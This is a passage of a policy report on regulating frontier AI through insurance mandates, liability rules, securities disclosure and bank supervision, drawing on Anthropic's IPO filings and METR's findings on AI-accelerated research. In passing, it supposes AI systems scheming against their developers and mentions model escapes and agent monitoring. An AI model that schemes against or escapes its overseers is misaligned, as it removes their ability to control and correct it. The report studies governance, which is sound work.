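Nuclear insurers also seem to have priced risk well. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. In a fleet of 100 reactors, that is the difference between an accident every four years and one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums also include profit and a margin for uncertainty, so some of that accuracy may have been luck.

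US reactors became much safer over the following decades, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit. But the government also licenses every reactor and keeps its own inspectors at the plants, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from insurers. The insurers have also kept their own exposure small. The most they will pay, adjusted for inflation, is not substantially more than in 1957.

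Underground fuel tanks provide better evidence because policy changed in one state and not in others. US tank owners must show they can pay to clean up a leak, and many states set up public funds that covered owners without charging more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied a state that closed its fund, so that owners had to buy private insurance. They used 14 years of records from individual sites and estimated that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. Insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks, and owners closed or replaced them.

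That study compares two kinds of cover, so it shows the value of pricing each risk separately rather than of requiring insurance. Judson Boomhower (2019) comes closer to testing a requirement. When Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds, which guarantee money for cleaning up wells, about 6% of producers left the market almost immediately. Most were small, often with poor environmental records, and pollution fell afterwards. Part of the benefit therefore came from driving companies out, and a costly AI mandate might do the same to smaller developers.

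Insurance seems to do less to reduce routine pollution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022), who found signs of moral hazard among insured companies, and Beibei Shi and colleagues (2023), who found at best a weak benefit in China. This fits Trout's view that insurers do more good when losses are large and rare, though the studies differ in country and method as well as in the size of the harm.

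Insurers can miss a danger altogether, as American insurers did with terrorism before September 2001. They usually included it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Bank loans often required terrorism insurance, so major construction projects stalled. Congress responded in 2002 by agreeing to share large losses with insurers.

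Insurance became available again, but there is little sign that insurers made attacks less likely. The federal programme charges nothing in advance and does not vary its charges with risk, and Trout cites evidence that this has made insurers less careful. The episode also shows that construction can stop when loans require insurance that is no longer available. The government restored the insurance rather than let the projects wait.

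### The case from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI insurance to repeat the failures of cyber insurance. Insurers have sold cyber cover for more than two decades, but Schwarcz and Wolff think this has done little to reduce customers' exposure to attacks.

Cyber insurers lacked data from the start. US states required companies to report breaches of personal data, but companies could usually keep ransomware attacks and espionage secret, and most did. Early policies therefore covered little except data breaches. AI incidents are often secret too. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

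The data that insurers did collect went out of date as attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. AI models also change quickly, and people find new uses for them, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Technical inspections would have revealed more, but brokers and customers disliked intrusive checks and could go to a competitor that asked for less. So insurers based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent $1 million on better security might see no reduction in its premium, so insurance gave it little reason to do so.

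Even determined cyber insurers did not always know which protections to demand. Their claims files often did not record what a victim had in place, partly because the lawyers who managed the response to an attack did not want a written record that could be used in court. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurers will know even less, because experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

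Finally, one failure could hit many of an insurer's customers at once. Thousands of companies use the same cloud services, and a few AI developers supply the models behind most AI products. Insurers respond by limiting their cover, which also limits what they would lose in a catastrophe.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers would mostly help AI companies avoid paying damages, for instance by hiring lawyers early or requiring symbolic safeguards. They prefer laws like California's SB 53, which requires developers to report incidents and so provides the kind of incident data that cyber insurers lacked.

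### Trout's reply

Trout replies that a lack of past claims matters less for AI than it seems. Testers can attack an AI model cheaply and repeatedly before anyone is hurt, whereas nobody could deliberately melt down a reactor to study the result. Human attackers may also matter less than in cyber insurance, unless AI systems begin to scheme against their developers.

Cyber insurers have improved, too. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers have broadly agreed to require measures such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity). Cyber insurance has also been profitable overall, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, but cyber claims in the United States that year were still only 32.4% of premiums. That share was much higher in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised premiums to make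 up the losses. Both the share and the premiums have since returned to pre-pandemic levels.

Trout adds that insurance can still do some good when insurers cannot judge a developer's safety. Premiums based on how widely people use the developer's models would make expansion more expensive. That could slow a race to release models, even if it gave developers no reason to test them better.

The reply answers the claim that insurers cannot set a workable price, but only partly answers the claim that they do not make customers safer. Long-run profits show that insurers charged enough, but they don't show that attacks became rarer. Continuous scanning is a better answer to the second claim, though it may be harder to apply to frontier AI. A scanner can check whether a company uses a known security measure, whereas METR and Anthropic disagreed about the pace of Anthropic's research even though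 METR had inside access.

Supporters and sceptics of compulsory insurance both want developers to disclose incidents, and the sceptics accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses. They disagree mainly about whether a specialist insurer could learn enough about frontier models to do so, and whether one would exist without government intervention.

### Two ways to write the law

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares two possible mandates and expects very different results from them.

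| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| What the policy covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Cover required | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusion of catastrophes | Allowed | Banned |
| Captive insurers | Allowed | Banned |
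| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum | A high rating, such as A or above from the agency AM Best |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Several insurers would compete to sell small policies, wait for claims and exclude the worst harms. The largest developers would use their captives, which are insurers they own. If Alphabet's captive insured Google DeepMind, the premium would stay inside Alphabet and no outsider would have a reason to scrutinize DeepMind's risks.

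The narrow mandate would force someone independent to study possible catastrophes in advance. The insurer would also have only a handful of customers, so it could examine each one closely. But Trout expects insurers to refuse to sell this much cover unless the government or the developers create a special institution to provide it.

The paper gives typical premiums as a percentage of the policy limit, which makes it possible to estimate the annual cost.

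| Type of cover | Rate | Premium for $100 million | Premium for $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05–0.5% | $50,000–$500,000 | $1 million–$10 million |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3–3% | $300,000–$3 million | $6 million–$60 million |
| AI catastrophe | 6–10% | $6 million–$10 million | $120 million–$200 million |

The AI rate comes from Trout's conversations with insurers about policies of a few hundred million dollars. The insurers were unlikely to offer much more than $500 million of cover at any price, so $200 million a year is a rough guide to what $2 billion of cover might cost. At that price, an insurer would break even, before expenses, if it paid the full $2 billion once every ten years.

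Anthropic could easily afford a premium of $200 million a year, which is about 26 hours of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The low cost also limits how much a discount could encourage safer practices. If good safety practices reduced the premium by a quarter, Anthropic would save $50 million a year, far less than it might earn by releasing an important model a month early.

A refusal to insure would matter much more if the law barred developers from training or releasing frontier models without cover, because an insurer could then stop a developer by declining to renew its policy. Compulsory insurance would work much like a licence, and would give insurers a legal power that no insurer of AI models has today.

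Policy limits also weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent catastrophes, because the insurer, like a bondholder, can lose only a fixed sum. If a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an insurer with a $2 billion limit expects to pay only $2 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to the public and $1 million to the insurer. A specialist insurer at risk of bankruptcy from a single claim would probably spend more than that, but still far less than the public would want.

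Weil, who supports compulsory insurance, accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, but argues that the same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters. Better security against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents would also reduce ordinary claims. This argument is persuasive for break-ins and escapes, but weaker for a danger such as help with biological weapons, where a developer might have no small claims before the catastrophe.

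### Losses no insurer can bear

If insurers would not sell the cover, developers could form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. If five developers agreed to share losses equally and one caused an accident that did $2 billion of damage, the other four would pay $1.6 billion, so each would want to know how carefully the others worked. Nuclear operators already have such a company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and most of the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals.

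*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. Dattani, Trout and Kvist all work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The mutual's members would be fierce competitors, unlike nuclear plants in different regions, which mostly did not compete. They might hide information from one another, or agree on standards that were easy for all of them to meet. US law exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law but still forbids boycotts, so the mutual could not expel a developer arbitrarily.

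A government could instead require insurance companies to form a joint underwriting association, a pool in which they share the premiums and claims for a risk that none wants to insure alone. Trout suggests that the threat of such a pool might persuade developers to organise a mutual, because the pool would charge more and might spend less on preventing accidents. However, the pool would be more independent of the developers than a mutual.

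Neither institution could pay for the largest catastrophes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests copying the three layers used for nuclear accidents. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million. All reactor operators share about the next $13 billion, whichever plant had the accident, and the government is responsible for the rest. The two private layers would cover about 1.4% of a $1 trillion loss. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop of this kind.

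Governments already insure companies against disasters informally, because they could hardly refuse to help the victims or let a vital industry collapse. A company that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. Charging for this protection in advance could restore some of that incentive, but only if the charge depends on risk. The US federal government used to charge nuclear plants according to their maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower the charge.

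Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a fee that developers would pay the government before each large training run. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in 10,000, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $100 million. The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, which would reward answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted, in order to encourage honesty. Because the fee is collected before training, the developer would pay even for the risk of a disaster that left no court able to collect damages. But a fee based only on computing power would repeat the flaw in the nuclear charge, so the experts would also have to judge each developer's safeguards, and they might disagree widely about an event that has never happened.

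### Insurance depends on liability

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If a model causes $1 billion of damage and a court decides that the developer is not liable, the insurer pays nothing and has no financial reason to prevent similar damage. A law that required $2 billion of cover would achieve little if courts rarely held developers liable.

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that senior figures around the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. But courts have set few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide the blame between the company that built a model and the customer who gave it instructions.

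The legal standard also affects whether insurers invest in safety. Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the developer was careless, and courts often judge this by comparing the developer with the rest of the industry. An insurer that covered every frontier developer might then avoid paying for better safety methods, because a higher standard at one developer would make the others look negligent. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its model caused, however careful it was. The insurer can then save money only by preventing harm or disputing that the model caused it, which makes safety engineering a better investment than lawyers.

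A model bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026) published in July would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and bar them from arguing that an AI model acted on its own. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers from lawsuits over some catastrophes. PPC Land (2026) reports that the bill covers events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or destroy at least $1 billion of property, and that OpenAI supports it. The protection would not apply if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). A developer that was only careless would owe nothing, so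 its insurer would lose most of its reason to care about the disasters that Trout's narrow mandate is meant to cover.

### Letting insurers choose the safety verifier

Compulsory insurance is still only a proposal for frontier AI. The laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which would use licensed verifiers, went to House committees the day it was introduced in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

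Weil would amend that bill so that an insurer did the verification or hired someone to do it. The government would set the minimum cover and check that the insurer could pay, which state insurance regulators already know how to do. The insurer would judge the developer's safety. Each policy would cover the whole developer for a year, and a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new review. Because premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

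The precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 to test electrical equipment. The insurers wanted honest results because they paid when buildings burned. An AI insurer would have a similar reason to hire a strict verifier, at least for losses within the policy limit.

Competition could weaken that incentive. If several insurers competed for five very large customers, a developer could choose the insurer with the least demanding verifier, as companies did in cyber insurance. A single mutual or pool would remove that choice, but a developer it rejected would have no other insurer, so the law would need to provide a quick appeal.

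## Can disclosure rules put AI safety before investors?

Disclosure rules have already put one important fact about AI safety before investors. On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. The rules did not require it to publish the evidence, and investors still paid more for the shares than the company had planned to charge.

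### How disclosure is meant to work

A company that sells securities to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its business, accounts and main risks. Once listed, it files quarterly and annual reports. Investors can sue if a filing misleads them, and they can sell their shares or vote against directors if they dislike what they learn. The SEC reviews whether a filing is complete but does not judge whether the company is safe.

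Materiality is the legal test of whether information matters enough to investors that a company must disclose it. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court called a fact material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts weigh both the probability and the size of an event that may never happen. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would destroy a $1.5 trillion company amounts to an expected loss of $1.5 billion a year, which many shareholders would want to know about.

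A company can keep even a material fact secret unless a specific rule requires disclosure or omitting the fact would make its other statements misleading. No SEC rule specifically requires companies to disclose dangerous abilities in AI models.

All this concerns financial materiality, meaning what affects investors' money. European law uses double materiality, which also counts a company's effects on people and the environment. Suppose criminals use a model to steal $500 million from strangers, and no court would hold the developer liable. The developer could probably leave the theft out of its disclosures under the American test, unless customers or regulators were likely to react. It would have to report the theft under the European test if the harm was severe enough, whatever the effect on profits.

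### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its registration statement, or S-1, on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company was more specific about AI speeding up its own research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for this, which applies when Anthropic observes that the pace of progress has doubled or expects it to, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traced how the wording changed over two weeks.

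| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and what it expected from future models |

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, published its own findings on 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the question and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

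METR also examined the risk report Anthropic published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

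Anthropic might have made the determination even if METR had not published, because it had warned investors three days earlier that it might soon meet the threshold.

Investors learned little about the basis for this judgment and could not check it independently. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected and when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted these from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

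The threshold also constrains Anthropic less than it might once have. The company used to promise to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be confident of safety, but it dropped that pledge in February, Semafor reported. It now plans closer monitoring of its AI development, security research, alignment assessments and further risk reports. A shareholder reading the November filing therefore had little reason to fear an expensive pause and some reason to expect faster products.

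### Liability for what a filing contains

A company is liable for a material false statement in a registration statement even if the mistake was honest. Its directors and its underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, are liable too unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. Underwriters are gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense because they question management before the sale and can refuse to proceed, and few banks could run an offering as large as Anthropic's. But the law gives them a reason to check whether the safety disclosures are accurate, not whether the models are safe, and their influence mostly ends when the shares are sold.

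In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for describing data-security problems as a possibility when it allegedly already knew of one. Anthropic's 2 November change is consistent with that ruling, since it replaced a warning that the company might miss an acceleration with an admission that it had. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court extended liability to opinions that omit important facts about how the company reached them. This could matter when a company's expectation is enough to meet a threshold. The statutory protection for honest forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

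However, investors can recover only their own losses. If a developer falsely reassured everyone about a danger to the public and its share price never fell, shareholders would have nothing to claim.

### Other developers' filings

OpenAI filed a confidential draft for its IPO with the SEC on 8 June, a week after Anthropic, and the public cannot read it yet (PitchBook, 2026). In September, Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reported that Altman considered it an "ill-advised moment to go public". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from private investors.

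SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, went public in June. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have filed annual reports for years. Their AI work is one part of a much larger business, so a safety problem at Google DeepMind could matter a great deal to the public without being material to Alphabet's shareholders. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and report under that exchange's rules.

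### Sustainability reporting

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting rules, which might seem better suited to AI safety, have been shrinking. The SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it the following month and stopped defending it in court in March 2025. The rule has never taken effect. In February 2026, the European Union narrowed its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The International Sustainability Standards Board's (ISSB) standards bind companies only where governments adopt them.

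| Rule | Test | Does it cover AI safety? | Which developers does it reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US climate rule | Financial materiality | No | None, since it never took effect |
| EU directive | Double materiality | Yes, if the harm is material, though no standard is specific to it | Large EU companies, and foreign groups with enough EU business |
| ISSB standards | Financial materiality | Yes, if it could affect cash flow or the cost of capital | None in the US through American law |

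The EU directive comes closest to requiring the right disclosures. Its standards cover the personal safety of consumers and effects on communities, and a company must also disclose any material impact that the standards miss. The directive covers foreign groups that have more than €450 million in annual revenue in the EU and a subsidiary or branch there with turnover above €200 million. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would pass the €450 million threshold with less than 1% of its sales in the EU. But foreign groups first report on the 2028 financial year, and each company initially judges which harms are material. A developer that thought its safeguards adequate might decide that a catastrophe was too unlikely to include.

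The general standard of the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) could require a developer to disclose a threatened ban on its models, because a ban would reduce its income. The standard would not cover harm that never affects the company's prospects. Japan is phasing in standards based on the ISSB's for its largest listed companies, which include SoftBank, a major shareholder in OpenAI. SoftBank would have to report risks to itself, so it would have to disclose safety problems at OpenAI only if they threatened the value of its stake.

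### What private debt need not disclose

Much of the borrowing for computing projects happens without public filings. Companies can sell bonds to large institutions without registering them, usually under an SEC rule called 144A. TeraWulf raised its $3.2 billion for Lake Mariner this way. If the issuer does not already publish reports, the rule entitles buyers to ask for its recent financial statements and a very brief description of its business. Issuers normally provide a longer offering document because buyers demand one, but the public has no right to see it.

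Defrauding the buyers of such bonds is still illegal. But the buyers cannot use the strict liability that applies to a registration statement, so they generally have to prove that the issuer meant to deceive them or was reckless. Loans can fall outside securities law altogether. In 2023 a federal appeals court held in *Kirschner v. JPMorgan* that the syndicated loan notes in that case were not securities.

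A private lender can demand far more information than any filing contains, including an evaluator's unredacted findings, but large investors have mainly asked about leases and cash flow. A developer's stock market listing therefore helps its private lenders too. Those who lent against Anthropic's chips early in 2026 did not get an early look at its accounts, but its next lenders can read about its revenue and its safety threshold in the same document.

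### Does mandatory disclosure change conduct?

Studies of mining and greenhouse gases suggest that disclosure rules can bring AI safety to investors' attention. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed mine owners to include their safety records in financial reports, although the government already published the same records online. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. After the change, safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Labour productivity also fell slightly, which suggests that the improvement raised the owners' costs.

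This is good evidence that it can matter where a fact appears, because the facts were not new. California already requires frontier developers to publish safety reports, so repeating their main findings in an annual report could conceivably have a similar effect.

In 2013 Britain began requiring listed companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared the industrial sites of affected firms with those of other European firms. Emissions at the affected firms fell by about 8% relative to the rest, with no clear loss of profit. Here too, regulators had already published data for each site.

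Yang, Muller and Liang found a similar 7% fall in emission rates at American power plants that had to report their emissions. But companies that also owned plants below the reporting threshold shifted some emissions to those plants. An AI rule that covered only released models could have the same flaw, because a developer could use its riskiest models internally without releasing them.

Mines and power plants report injuries and tonnes of carbon dioxide, which investors can compare across companies and years. AI safety has no comparable measure, and a count of serious incidents would make the developers that search hardest for them look the least safe.

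### Shareholder votes

Shareholders can also ask a company to disclose more. In the United States, an investor who has held a modest stake for long enough can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, though the result rarely binds the board.

| Company | Date | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | About 21% |
| Apple | February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 37% |
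| Meta | May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | About 17% |
| Netflix | June 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 43% |

The Meta result understates outside support. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes, so 17% of the total was more than 40% of the votes he does not control. Still, none of these proposals covered whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A union federation submitted the two with the most support, both to companies that mainly use AI in their business. Companies can also leave proposals off the ballot more easily now because, for the 2025–26 season, the SEC's staff stopped ruling on most disputes over exclusions.

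Some large investors have published what they expect of company boards on AI. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, asked boards in 2023 to take responsibility for AI, explain how their systems work and manage the risks. Glass Lewis, which advises funds on how to vote, may recommend voting against directors whose poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders, but this policy does not cover harm to anyone else.

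Shareholder votes have even less power at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, so a safety proposal the founders opposed would fail even if every other shareholder backed it. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally chooses the majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

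Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of responsible AI development. Delaware law gives shareholders of a listed company of this kind an unusual right to sue if they believe the directors have failed to do so, provided they hold at least $2 million of shares. At the first day's closing price, that is about 20,600 shares, which any large fund could afford. Winning would be hard, because the law protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and not plainly unreasonable.

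### Standard warnings

Critics of disclosure expect lawyers to fill it with warnings that could apply to any company. A long list of possible disasters protects the company from lawsuits but gives readers little idea which ones are likely. Mowshowitz found Anthropic's filing repetitive and complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of controlling AI as an ordinary business matter.

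The three versions of the acceleration warning are a partial answer. The first described a general possibility, the second made an admission about the past, and the third stated a specific determination. Zinner found no separate announcement of that determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The threat of liability may have contributed to these changes, although nobody outside the company knows why it made them. Specific wording also seems to matter to investors. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that share prices and trading react more strongly to risk warnings that name particular people, places and amounts.

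The improvement depended on Anthropic having a written threshold to report against. A developer without one could describe the same acceleration as "continued progress in our research", and an investor would struggle to prove that this was misleading.

### When investors like the risk

A more serious objection is that disclosing a danger can make a company more attractive to investors. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, but eight days after disclosing that it had met the threshold, it set the price at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17% above the IPO price on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above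 IPO price*, 2026).

These prices count against the idea that disclosure alone would make dangerous research expensive to finance. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to competitors if the plan fails. On that view, the threshold is a sign that the plan is working. The prices do not show that investors rewarded the risk itself, however, because the amended filings also contained new financial results, including a $567 million operating loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

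A simple model shows why shareholders might welcome it. Let g be the share by which faster research would raise the company's value, and p the chance that it instead causes a disaster that wipes the company out. The shares are worth more with the faster research if

(1 − p)(1 + g) > 1

which means p must be less than g / (1 + g). If g is 30%, shareholders gain on average as long as the chance of ruin is below about 23%. The public would hardly accept odds like that.

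A diversified investor has more to lose. Suppose a pension fund holds 1% of its assets in the developer, and the disaster would also take 10% off everything else it owns. With the same g, the fund gains 0.3% of its assets if all goes well and loses 10.9% if it doesn't, so it should oppose the research once the chance of disaster passes about 2.7%. This is the best financial argument for expecting large, diversified investors to care about AI safety. The argument is weaker if faster AI also helps the other companies they own. A 1% gain across the rest of the portfolio would raise the fund's limit to about 11%.

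## What may financial regulators and public lenders require?

Financial regulators can require a bank to deal with AI safety only where unsafe conduct threatens the bank or the wider financial system. They generally cannot tell a bank to turn away a careless developer just because its models might hurt other people. Public lenders, such as export credit agencies, have more freedom because they write the terms of their own loans. So far, they have used that freedom for security and trade and hardly at all for the safety of AI models.

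### The supervisor's tools

Prudential supervision is official oversight of whether banks and insurers can bear their own losses. Its main tool is the capital requirement, which makes a bank fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, so that shareholders take losses before depositors do. The amount required depends on the loan's risk weight. If a bank must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted loans, a $1 billion loan with a weight of 100% needs $100 million of shareholders' money. If the regulator raises the weight to 150%, the same loan needs $150 million.

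Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. At 12% for shareholders and 4% for depositors and other creditors, the yearly cost of funding the loan rises from $48 million to $52 million. The bank has to charge 0.4 percentage points more to earn what it did before. In general,

Δr = k × Δw × (e − d)

where Δr is the increase in the loan's interest rate, k the capital ratio, Δw the change in the risk weight, e the return shareholders expect and d the cost of other funding. Here that is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.08, or 0.4%. On $10 billion of borrowing it comes to $40 million a year, which Anthropic took in about every five hours in the third quarter of 2026. The increase would matter more to a small data-centre owner with thin profits.

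The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, already varies risk weights by project stage. Its standard weight for an unrated project-finance loan is 130% during construction and 100% once the project is operating, because a half-built project earns nothing. A regulator that wanted a higher weight for careless AI developers would likewise need reason to think that they default more often, and no record yet shows that they do.

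Concentration limits stop a bank from lending too much to one borrower. Under the Basel standards, a large bank can lend a borrower, or a group of connected borrowers, no more than 25% of its core capital. A bank with $200 billion of core capital could lend $50 billion, more than all of Anthropic's chip debt. The limit becomes tighter if a supervisor counts separate companies as one borrower because they would probably fail together. The five project companies that rent buildings to Fluidstack might count as connected, since they all depend on the same tenant.

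Supervisors also run stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical crisis, and send examiners to read loan files and question staff. They issue guidance to tell banks what they expect. It usually lacks the force of law, but banks tend to follow it because the same supervisors inspect them.

### Arguing for safety as a credit risk

All these powers exist to keep lenders solvent, so a supervisor has to justify a safety condition by the losses it would prevent at banks.

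Suppose a bank has $5 billion of loans that are repaid from one AI developer's rent. Its credit officers estimate a 2% chance each year that a government will keep the developer's models off the market long enough to cause a default. The bank would lose 40% of the amount lent in a default, so its expected loss is $40 million a year. If regular outside evaluation halved the chance of a default from this cause, the expected loss would fall by $20 million a year.

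An examiner could ask how the bank arrived at 2%, and what would happen to the loans if the developer's models were off the market for six months. To answer, the bank would need to know something about the developer's safety practices, so it would have a reason to ask for an evaluator's certificate, and the examiner would not have to judge any model.

The evidence for this argument is weak. The June order against Anthropic's models barely affected the company's revenue, so a sceptical banker could fairly call the 2% figure a guess. The argument also fails for any danger that would cost lenders nothing, and for Google DeepMind, because Alphabet would keep paying its debts.

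American supervisors may soon need firmer evidence before they can require a bank to change its practices. In October 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed to define an "unsafe or unsound practice" mainly by its likely material harm to a bank's finances. Much of their power to correct a bank depends on finding such a practice.

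### What supervisors are doing about AI lending

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, is considering a review of their data-centre loans. EconoTimes' *ECB Considers Review of Banks’ Data Center Lending Risks* (2026) reports that inspectors might check projects' expected cash flows, the value banks put on collateral and the money they set aside for defaults. The ECB has not decided the scope, but any review would be narrower than its earlier examination of loans to heavily indebted companies, which strained its relations with banks.

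The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) estimates AI-related lending at about €62 billion, or 1.2% of what euro area banks have committed to companies. The real exposure could be considerably larger, because the estimate leaves out loans to special purpose vehicles, which are the usual borrowers in this market, and some data centres that official statistics class as property.

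In the United States, the main exercise is the Federal Reserve's yearly stress test. The Fed puts the largest banks' exposure to the businesses behind advanced computing at close to $1 trillion. The June 2026 test simulated a severe recession in which 32 banks would lose more than $708 billion on loans. Their combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points and all of them passed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US Fed says large banks in good shape to weather severe recession*. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this was the smallest fall since the Fed reformed the test in 2020, and that the Fed left banks' capital buffers unchanged while it considered further reforms.

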